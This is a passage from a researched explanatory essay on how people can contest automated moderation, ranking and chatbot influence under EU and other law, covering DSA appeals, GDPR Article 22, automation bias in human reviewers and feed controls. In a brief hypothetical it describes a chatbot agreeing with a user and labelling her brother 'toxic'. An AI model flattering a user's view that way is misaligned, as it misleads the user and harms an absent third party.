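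Joan could complain to a regulator, but that probably wouldn't get her post back. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, received 2,033 complaints about breaches of the DSA in 2025, according to its *Activity report 2025* (2026). Many people objected to poorly explained account suspensions or unclear removals, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. The regulator considers whether a platform has broken the DSA, and it tells people on its form that it isn't responsible for getting illegal content taken down.

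### Does the system serve censorship?

Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025) reports that allies of US President Donald Trump call the DSA a tool of "foreign censorship", which the EU denies. The European Commission can defend the law by pointing to the nearly 50 million decisions that platforms have reversed. It also reports that in the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, not to remove content that someone had reported as illegal. This weakens the charge but doesn't disprove it, since a company might write stricter terms to satisfy regulators.

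Critics have a better argument in the appeals themselves, which show that organised groups can use the right of appeal to press for removals. Among the cases it reviewed, Appeals Centre Europe ruled 1,350 times that a platform should have taken a post down, and only 306 times that it should have left one up. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or monitor the media brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left online. The Centre found that platforms were wrong in 70% of hate speech cases about content left online, but because these organisations chose which posts to pursue, that figure does not measure how platforms treat reported hate speech in general.

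But this imbalance comes largely from the missing evidence. About 60% of eligible disputes came from people who wanted their own account or post back, and the Centre could seldom review those cases. If platforms supplied the content, far more of its rulings would concern these people. The Centre also doesn't automatically favour removal. When people reported misinformation that a platform had left up, the Centre agreed with the platform 69% of the time. It judges posts by the platform's own rules, and platforms often ignore its calls for removal. In the three organisations' cases, the Centre knew of only a handful of rulings that platforms had carried out.

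### What a successful appeal can't restore

A successful appeal can restore a post or an account and clear the user's record with the platform. In December 2025 a Czech photographer appealed to the Appeals Centre after Facebook removed an artistic nude. The Centre found that the picture followed the rules, and Meta restored it in March 2026. The appeal took about three months, but the picture was presumably still of interest to viewers.

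Joan's post would have lost its value faster. If the council voted on the sale three weeks after the removal, an internal complaint upheld within the hour would have saved nearly all of that value. A ruling from a dispute body after the average 65 days would have come more than six weeks too late. She would have her post back, but her neighbours would have made up their minds without reading it. Some of them might have replied with facts she didn't know, so she also lost a chance to reconsider her own view.

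A successful appeal against content left online may also fail to correct what people already believe. In March 2026 a media organisation contested a TikTok video that used AI to make a real newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The Appeals Centre ruled that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April. Even if TikTok had removed it on the day of the ruling, the removal would not have told people who had already believed the video that it was fake.

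A platform could make up some of the loss by showing a restored post to the followers who missed it, or by sending a correction to people who watched a fake, but Article 20 requires it only to reverse its decision. The DSA lets users claim compensation when a platform's breach of its duties has caused them damage. This might help someone who earns a living from videos, but it would be of little use to Joan, who lost no money.

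## Does a right to human review keep human judgement in the decision?

If Joan complains to the network about her removed post, the DSA bars the network from using software alone to decide her complaint. Suppose the complaint goes to Tom, a reviewer at the company. His screen shows the post, the label "harassment" and a score of 91%, and he has 200 more complaints to review that day. If he clicks "uphold" after ten seconds, he has given Joan a human review, but he probably hasn't judged the post himself.

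Several other laws require human involvement in automated decisions or let people request it. They mostly concern jobs, loans and income, so Joan could seldom use them to contest a feed. But they are the most developed attempts to keep human judgement in decisions that software makes, and any right to contest AI's influence on beliefs would probably borrow from them.

### What the laws require

| Law | What it provides | Position in December 2026 |
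|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Limits on decisions by software alone, and a right to human intervention | In force since 2018, with changes under negotiation |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | Permission for most such decisions, with safeguards | In force since February 2026 |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can effectively oversee | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
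| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | A right to an explanation | Originally due in August 2026, but of uncertain use before December 2027 |
| California: SB 947 | A human check before some sackings and disciplinary measures | Applies from July 2027 |
| Colorado: Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act | Disclosure, correction and reconsideration | Detailed rules still in draft in October 2026 |

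Article 22 is the model for much of the rest. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out three conditions for it to apply: there must be a decision, software alone must have made it, and it must have legal effects or affect the person "similarly significantly", as the automatic refusal of an online credit application does. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The refusal of Joan's newsletter might not qualify, since she would have to show that it affected her as seriously as a refused loan.

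In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new version would turn a person's right not to face decisions made by software alone into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also settle what "necessary" for a contract means, so that a bank could let software alone decide on loans even if its staff could do so just as well.

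The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council, resisted part of this. The Council's first draft dropped the restructuring of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi, which welcomed the change of direction. A later draft from June, in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), also words Article 22 as a right, but it appears to keep the Commission's looser reading of "necessary". The Council agreed its final position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations can start once the European Parliament has a position too. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

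The United Kingdom has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there may let software alone make significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as political opinions and religious beliefs. The new rules define a decision by software alone as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

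To address this problem, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. But the EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. For systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, the National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports a 12-month delay, to August 2028.

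Article 86 covers some decisions that Article 22 misses. It lets a person ask for an explanation of a decision's main elements and the role an AI system played in it, even if a human made the final choice. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide to the original timetable from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, says the right starts on 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the duties on those systems don't start until December 2027. An organisation that receives a request before then could argue that it has nothing to explain yet.

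California's law is narrower but more specific about the reviewer's job. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or sack someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must first corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't, the employer may not use the output. The employee learns of this only afterwards, in a written notice. In 2025 the governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required advance notice.

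### The Uber decision

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software block drivers' accounts. The French regulator, CNIL, which received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers and cooperated in the case, summarises the finding in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The Dutch authority concluded that these were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention".

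PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* adds that the conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022 and that the authority found a second breach, because Uber hadn't told drivers enough about how it made the decisions. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The authority says Uber has since stopped the practice. Uber has appealed. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the company fundamentally disagrees with the authority's decision and considers the fine disproportionate. Uber also says that people now take part in blocking decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

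The case shows how severely a regulator may treat the absence of a reviewer, but not how much a reviewer has to do. If Uber had employed someone to click "confirm" on every suspension, the authority would have had to decide whether that person's involvement was meaningful. European regulators said in 2017 that "a token review" is not enough. In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch authority went further and argued that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when warranted.

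The EU's highest court has made token review less useful as a defence. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore still apply to the score even if a bank employee formally approves or refuses the loan. By the same reasoning, an organisation whose reviewers nearly always follow a score might struggle to show that the reviewers make the decisions.

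Without a strict test of what reviewers do, Article 22 would give companies a reason to hire people to agree with software. In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation", in which people rubber-stamp decisions in an otherwise fully automated process, and rules written for full automation no longer apply. Joan would be worse off with such a reviewer than with none if his presence meant she lost the right to ask for a real one.

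Hennis, a consultant, proposes three tests of a genuine review. The reviewer must be able to reach a different result, and do so often enough to prove it. The reviewer must see why the software flagged this particular person. The reviewer must also have the time, training and standing to disagree with the software. These tests are sensible to apply to Tom, but they rest on the assumption that a reviewer who is free to disagree will do so in the right cases.

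### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily, even when other information suggests that it is wrong. It can lead Tom to remove a harmless post because the software flagged it, or to miss a real threat because the software didn't. Psychologists also describe complacency, in which people stop checking a system that is usually right. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention. It affected experts too, and simple practice didn't eliminate it.

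Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured the bias in radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 breast scans into standard categories of suspicion, and showed them a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. For 12 of the scans, the suggestion was deliberately wrong. The share of scans that the radiologists put in the right category was:

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
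|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group chose the wrong category for more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. The conditions differed from those in a hospital, and a wrong category doesn't always lead to the wrong treatment. Still, these trained people looked at the evidence itself, which many reviewers of automated decisions don't get to do.

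People can also err in the other direction by trusting their own judgement when the software is better. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, cite studies of both problems and attribute both to users being unable to tell when a system is likely to be wrong. How often reviewers overrule the software is an imperfect measure of human review, because some of those reversals will be mistakes.

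The effect of human review depends heavily on which cases reach the reviewer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Tom corrects 40% of the software's wrong decisions and mistakenly reverses 4% of its right ones. In the first column below, he reviews every decision, 5% of which are wrong. In the second, he reviews only the decisions that users contest, 30% of which are wrong.

| | Every decision | Contested decisions only |
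|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong before the review | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong decisions that Tom corrects | 20 | 12 |
| Right decisions that Tom spoils | 38 | 3 |
| Wrong after the review | 68 | 21 |

Review reduces the number of errors only if p × c is greater than (1 − p) × r, where p is the share of decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and r is the share of right decisions that he reverses. When Tom reviews every decision, he overrules the software 58 times and leaves more errors than he found, although his overrulings would look like independent judgement in an audit. He reduces errors somewhat if he hears only contested cases, and he might do better than the table suggests, because people who contest a decision usually explain what is wrong with it.

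This is a reason to value a right to ask for review, as in Article 22, and not only a duty to have someone glance at every decision. But every error has the same weight in these numbers. An employer might reasonably accept wrongly keeping a few more employees in order to wrongly dismiss fewer, which would justify reviewing every dismissal. A right to ask also helps only people who know they have it. According to PPC Land, a survey by the Dutch authority found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know of their right to human intervention.

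### Can a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people can't perform the oversight required of them, as research on automation bias suggests. He concludes that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial software and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

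Suppose the network's harassment filter can't tell a threat from angry criticism of a politician. If it acted alone, critics would have a strong case for withdrawing it. With Tom there, the company can answer that a person reviews every complaint, and critics end up arguing about Tom instead of the filter. If he upholds the removal of Joan's post, the mistake is his as well. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they barely control.

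Amazon used the same defence for its warehouse system. In 2018 a lawyer for the company told a US labour agency that the system tracked workers' productivity and automatically generated warnings and sackings "without input from supervisors". When journalists published the letter in 2019, Amazon denied that it sacked people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. About 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse, which employed about 2,500, had lost their jobs for inefficiency in a little over a year. We would learn far more about the process from how many sackings supervisors had prevented, and on what evidence, than from the existence of an override.

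Green argues that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the justification and approve or reject it. Under a rule like this, the network would have to justify its filter before Joan had anything to appeal. But Green's proposal is for public bodies, which owe the public an account of what they do, and it is less clear who would approve a private company's software.

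His first point is also open to challenge, because people don't always fail at oversight. The research shows that they often fail when they have little time and little information besides the software's answer. If reviewers do better under other conditions, the law could require those conditions and refuse to count reviews that don't meet them. Green's demand for evidence in advance would then be a good way to enforce them. His second point still applies to systems whose basic purpose is the problem, since even a perfect reviewer of individual sackings has no power to ask whether warehouses should measure workers by the minute.

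### What happens to the reviewer's own judgement

Buijsman and colleagues look at the autonomy of people who make decisions with AI's help, such as doctors, judges and financial advisers, whereas most writing on autonomy and AI concerns the people whom decisions affect. They define domain-specific autonomy as a person's capacity to govern their own actions within one field of skill. Its two parts are competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements in that field, and the authenticity of the values that guide those judgements.

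Competence suffers first because AI systems give few signs that they are failing. A cracked shovel handle feels wrong in the hand, and radiographers know which faults to expect from a scanner and can pause the scan when a patient moves. An AI system's answers are just as fluent when a case is unlike anything in its training data. Confidence scores help only partly, because a system can give a high score to an answer that is badly wrong. Tom's screen would show 91% whether or not the software had taken into account that Joan's post was about a public official. He needs to know when to doubt the software, but nothing it shows him helps him learn that.

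Over time, people can lose the skills they would need to disagree. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which financial professionals who came to rely more on decision support said they knew less about their customers and about how to do tasks unaided. Auditors who had mainly worked with support systems did worse on audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. In another study, students wrote better comments on each other's work with an AI tool's help, but much worse ones once researchers took the tool away. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that this last study didn't test for a loss of skill over time, so the students may never have acquired the skill.

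Stronger evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors began using AI in some examinations to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the fall. But if AI was the cause, it weakened the doctors' ability to find adenomas within months, even though they were still practising that skill.

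Buijsman and colleagues think a programmer can reasonably give up some ability to write code alone if she achieves more with an assistant. But the purpose of a reviewer is to know better than the software in some cases. If he can no longer do that, the organisation has lost its safeguard, even though its procedures are the same.

According to Buijsman and colleagues, values can also shift without the person noticing. Suppose Tom started his job believing that people may be as rude as they like about a councillor's public conduct. The software scores posts partly by their tone, and after two years of reading its scores he has come to think that anger itself is the offence. Nobody argued him into this view. Under Christman's test, the view is not his own if he would feel alienated from it on learning how he acquired it. Such changes are much harder to demonstrate than a fall in detected adenomas,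 because Tom might instead have changed his mind after seeing what abuse does to people.

If the software did cause the change in Tom's standard, it would affect more people than Tom, because he decides what the whole town may read. The change also wouldn't show up in the company's statistics. Meta measures a filter's accuracy by counting how many of its decisions are later reversed, so measured accuracy rises when reviewers adopt the filter's standard and reverse fewer decisions.

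Buijsman and colleagues recommend four safeguards. In Tom's job, they might look like this:

- Warnings of likely failure: the software tells him that a post concerns a local dispute of a kind it has rarely seen.
- A careful division of roles: the software collects the earlier messages between Joan and the councillor, and Tom decides whether they amount to harassment.
- Training that protects skills: he regularly judges some complaints without seeing any score.
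- Friction in the right places: before he can uphold a removal, he has to write down which rule the post broke and why.

Each of these slows Tom down, which is partly the aim. The warnings depend on the software's ability to recognise unfamiliar cases, which is still limited. The unaided cases could justify their cost to the company, because comparing them with his other decisions would also show how far the score is influencing him.

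### When review works

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate with the help of a score that estimates the risk to the child. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault and overruling the system could require a supervisor's approval.

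Unlike Tom, these workers knew what the caller had said and could consult the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the case. The study covered real decisions, so it is more relevant to reviewers than a laboratory test, but it can't isolate why the workers succeeded. They may also have been unusually experienced, or unusually aware of how a mistake could harm a child.

Independent evidence helps less if the reviewer sees the software's answer first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), where participants judged whether defendants were guilty. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system made them less accurate, particularly when they received it before forming their own judgement. Tom should therefore read Joan's post, and her explanation of it, before he sees the label. California's requirement to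 corroborate the output is weak in this respect because the reviewer starts with the output and then looks for support. A manager's evaluation may also rest on the same productivity figures that the system used, in which case it can't corroborate the output.

Time seems to matter for a similar reason. Complacency arises when attention is divided, so a reviewer with 200 complaints in the queue is likely to become complacent. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 participants that tested ways to make people think harder about an AI's suggestions. Some participants had to wait before they saw the suggestion, some had to decide first, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did, but they didn't eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs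 least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. More time therefore helps mainly those reviewers who have something to examine and are inclined to examine it.

There is less direct evidence about authority. A reviewer whose conclusions nobody has to follow may correct very little, as User Rights' experience with Meta shows. But formal authority isn't enough, since Amazon's supervisors had it. The Allegheny staff overruled wrong scores even though it took extra effort, which suggests that good grounds for disagreeing may matter more than an easy procedure. What a workplace rewards probably matters too. If Tom's manager makes him explain every reversal as a delay, Tom will learn to agree, whatever powers his contract gives him.

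Outsiders can't tell from a signature whether any of these conditions existed. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by Kerry Thornhill on Colorado's draft rules, proposes that organisations record at the time what a human decision-maker considered. Applicants would also get the specific grounds of a decision, such as four months of recorded experience where the employer required twelve, and protection from avoidable harm while the review is pending. A court or regulator could have used such records to check whether Tom opened Joan's explanation and how long he spent on it. The records can be faked or filled in mechanically, but requiring reviewers to record a reason at least makes them think of one.

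Proper review costs money, and the penalties for skipping it vary widely. Uber's fine came to about 1.85% of its worldwide annual turnover. Under California's law, the penalty is up to $500 per violation, and workers can't sue, so enforcement depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. If a careful review of one dismissal costs an employer $100 in staff time, skipping it saves money on average if the chance of paying the full $500 is below one in five.

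## How can people challenge an influence when there is no single decision to appeal?

Tom can review the removal of Joan's post because the network decided to remove it and told her so, but he has nothing to review when the ranking system puts the newspaper's story too low for her to see. He can't help with the verdict on her brother either, because another company's chatbot produced it in a few seconds in reply to her question.

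Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't fit either case well because it requires a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. In draft guidelines from September 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) wrote that it "cannot be excluded" that showing someone particular content through a recommender system is such a decision, notably when the consequences for the person can be serious. This might help a teenager whose feed has filled with self-harm videos, but probably not Joan, who missed a story about a sports ground.

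Part of the difficulty is that each decision has a tiny effect. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, X's ranking moved political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks. Someone who sees 200 posts a day would see 9,800 in that time, so each post accounts for about a hundred-thousandth of a standard deviation on average. No court would call that significant. A court could instead treat the seven weeks as one decision, but review would make little sense as a remedy, because no reviewer could reconsider 9,800 placements and the user couldn't say which ones were wrong.

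Joan was free to ignore the chatbot's answer, so the company could argue that the only decision was hers. Her brother may lose his relationship with her as a result, and he doesn't know that she asked.

### Rules about the ranking system itself

Some articles of the DSA regulate the ranking system instead of each result. According to the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. The explanation must cover the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Joan could learn from it that the network predicts her reactions and gives comments a lot of weight, but not what it left out of her feed last week.

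Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data such as past clicks. Many platforms meet this duty with a chronological feed. If Joan follows the newspaper and switches to such a feed, its story appears in order of posting time, however unlikely she is to react to it. Where a platform offers several versions, Article 27(3) requires a control for choosing between them that users can reach directly and easily from the feed.

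*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the first court case about these rules. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but it was hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever users reopened them or moved to another section. In April 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam after talks with the company failed. On 2 October 2025 the court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice and make the option easy to reach. It reasoned that users who open another part of the app aren't deliberately cancelling their earlier choice, and that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

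In this case, an organisation could bring the claim on everyone's behalf, and it only had to show that the design made a legally required choice hard to exercise. Nobody had to identify a wrongly ranked post or prove that a feed had changed anyone's mind. This kind of claim is much better suited to challenging a feed's influence than an individual appeal.

The case was still too slow for Bits of Freedom, which had wanted the change before the Dutch election that October. Meta made it on 6 January 2026, and about 4% of users didn't get it until at least mid-March. On appeal, Meta dropped its substantive objections the day before the hearing and contested only procedural points. The appeal judges upheld the order in March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty for non-compliance to €10 million. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order covers only users in the Netherlands,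 and Meta maintains that the matter should be handled by the European Commission and other regulators, not national courts. As of July 2026, when Fabbri wrote, the Commission had issued no guidance on what a compliant control looks like.

According to EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which the group sent to the Belgian regulator in March, YouTube users who want recommendations without profiling have to turn off their watch history, and so lose the list of videos they have seen. The account setup screens don't mention that this is how to get the other feed, but they do warn that turning the history off will affect recommendations in other Google products. The complaint presents only one side, but anyone can check the obstacle it describes by opening the app. The EDPB similarly holds that fairness requires platforms to present the options equally, without nudging users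 towards the profiled one.

A switch can also come too late, as the one-way effect in the experiment on X suggests. And it offers only the options the company has built. Joan can refuse profiling, but Article 38 doesn't let her ask for more council news.

### Risks to society as a whole

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA come closest to treating gradual influence as a problem in its own right. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that they apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population. Each year, the companies that run these services must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the services' design and use, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the list of risks, which includes negative effects on civic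 discourse, elections and mental well-being. Companies must consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to each risk.

The Commission applied these articles to TikTok's main feed on 6 November 2026. It objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, 2026). TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. It has called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can still respond to them (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit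 hole effect'*, 2026).

The legal theory doesn't require any single video to be harmful. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that harm can come from cumulative exposure even when every video follows the platform's rules. TikTok accepts this in its own risk report. The company uses what it calls dispersion models to avoid showing similar videos in a row on themes that may become a problem when repeated.

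The report doesn't say how much repetition the dispersion models allow. TikTok rated the remaining risk as "Medium" after these measures, based partly on the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the dispersion models work on videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth sad video in a row. The rating also covers a broad group of "online engagement risks", so it's hard to tell how TikTok judged this one. To challenge such a feed, outsiders need figures such as how often users receive a run of similar videos and how long the run lasts.

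This kind of case is harder to make about opinions than about mental health. Most people agree that a feed shouldn't deepen a teenager's depression, but they disagree about how much council news it should show and which changes in a town's politics count as damage. A regulator that decided such questions would itself exert a lot of influence. It could reduce this danger by examining the process, such as whether a company had tested the effects of its weights before an election, without judging the resulting opinions.

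### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The main ban has several parts, and all of them have to apply:

1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
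3. They lead someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

The hidden posts in Joan's town show how much these conditions exclude. Secretly hiding one side of the argument looks deceptive, and it impaired Joan's ability to judge the issue. But the only result was that she came to believe something true. Unless she then voted or acted differently and someone suffered significant harm, the ban probably doesn't apply. The chatbot that called her brother toxic might have done more harm, but nobody designed it to mislead her, and a tendency to agree with users is hard to describe as a purposeful technique.

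The Act also lists AI systems intended to influence elections, referendums or people's votes as high-risk. It excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a campaign's leaflet rounds. The list would cover a chatbot that a party builds to win over undecided voters, but probably not a social network's ordinary feed, even if the feed shifted more votes, because the company intends it to hold people's attention. Even after the duties for listed systems begin in December 2027, the right to an explanation in Article 86 would do little for a persuaded voter, because she has made the decision herself.

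For an individual like Joan, these rules come to this:

| Rule | What it covers | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 27 and 38 | Disclosed ranking criteria and a feed without profiling | Read the criteria, switch feeds, and complain or sue if the switch doesn't work |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Risks to society from the largest services | Complain to a regulator, which may use her evidence |
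| AI Act, Article 5 | Harmful manipulation | Complain to a national authority |
| AI Act, high-risk list | Systems meant to influence votes | From December 2027, complain if the maker neglects its duties |

Only Articles 27 and 38 let her change anything without persuading an authority to act, but they were written for feeds. An answer without profiling would hardly have helped with her brother, because the word "toxic" came mainly from how the company had trained its model and from what she had typed.

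### Telling the feed what is wrong with it

Most feeds have a button for rejecting a post. Pressing "not interested" on YouTube records a signal against that video, which should lower the scores of similar videos. Two studies reached very different conclusions about whether this works.

For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla gave 22,722 volunteers a browser extension with a button for rejecting YouTube videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, the button sent YouTube one kind of feedback or none. The researchers then compared how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, and "not interested" prevented only 11%.

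In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) used automated accounts. Each account watched many videos on one topic until the topic took up more of its home page, then tried one way to remove it. YouTube's "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88% of the recommendations on that topic, but it had little effect on the suggestions shown beside the video being played.

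The difference probably comes from how persistently the user objects. An automated account presses the button repeatedly about the same topic, while a person presses it occasionally and keeps watching similar videos. Another reason may be that, as YouTube told Mozilla, its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. That worry is reasonable, but under this design YouTube, not the user, decides how much an objection changes the recommendations.

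Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% didn't know that the button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it, which is a little under half of all respondents. Isola criticises TikTok for judging such tools by how many people use them, which doesn't show whether they reduce harmful repetition. Both use and effect need to be measured, because a button changes people's feeds only if they use it and it works.

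A more basic fault for Joan is that the button can only remove things she has been shown. She never saw the newspaper's story, so she could not use the button on it.

### Telling the feed what you want

People can ask for what is missing with a written instruction. Joan could write, "Show me anything about the council, even if I don't usually click on it." A language model would turn this into search terms, gather matching posts, and score each one by how well it fits her request. Her belief that a citizen should follow council business would then directly affect which posts she sees, whatever she clicks on.

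*Bonsai* (El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2025) tested a system of this kind with 15 users of the social network Bluesky over several weeks. Participants described the feed they wanted in ordinary language and could inspect and adjust each stage of how it was built. They used it to find new material, filter out irrelevant or toxic posts, and separate what they wanted to read from what usually held their attention. Using the system took more effort than they were used to. A study of 15 volunteers can't show how many people would make that effort every week, or whether doing so would change their views.

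The language model has to interpret the request, which brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. If it classifies a post about a councillor's business interests as not "about the council", Joan won't see the post or learn that it was left out. A feed built on instructions should therefore let her look through a sample of the posts it excluded. Her instruction also reflects the values she holds when she writes it, which the old feed may have influenced.

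Third-party rankers go further and let someone other than the platform choose the order of posts. On Bluesky, anyone can run a feed service. When a user opens one of these feeds, the app gets a list of posts from the service and shows them in the order given. The town library could offer a feed of everything local about the sports ground, and Joan could subscribe to it without leaving the network or her friends. If she came to think the library favoured the council, she could switch to another feed. Being able to switch gives her some power over the ranker without any appeal procedure.

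A browser extension can reorder a feed without the platform's cooperation. Piccardi and colleagues used one in their experiments, as did Stray and colleagues. Their results suggest that an outside ranker can affect people's attitudes as well as what they see. But both teams recruited their participants, so the experiments don't show how many people would choose such a ranker for themselves.

Outside rankers can also make things worse. Joan might subscribe to a feed run by people determined to keep the sports ground, and her brother to one run by the developer who hopes to buy it. A feed's operator may also learn a lot about what its subscribers read, and it needs money to pay for its computers. If each operator had to say who pays for its feed and what it favours, Joan would still be better placed than she is with the network's own feed.

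Perhaps few people use any of these controls. Before the experiment on X, only about a quarter of participants used the chronological feed, although everyone could. The European Commission apparently has no general figure, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research into how often people use such settings, including the feed without profiling. Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the control that Bits of Freedom won for them. If most don't, Articles 27 and 38 will protect only a minority, and the shared effects on a town or an electorate will remain.

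### Chatbots that answer with questions

Users can already give a chatbot instructions, so more control of that kind changes less than it does in a feed. Some researchers would rather change the form of the chatbot's answers. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, starts from a dilemma. People face increasingly complicated choices, and those who refuse AI's help may become ineffective. But if they let AI frame every choice, their guiding priorities will come less and less from themselves, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life".

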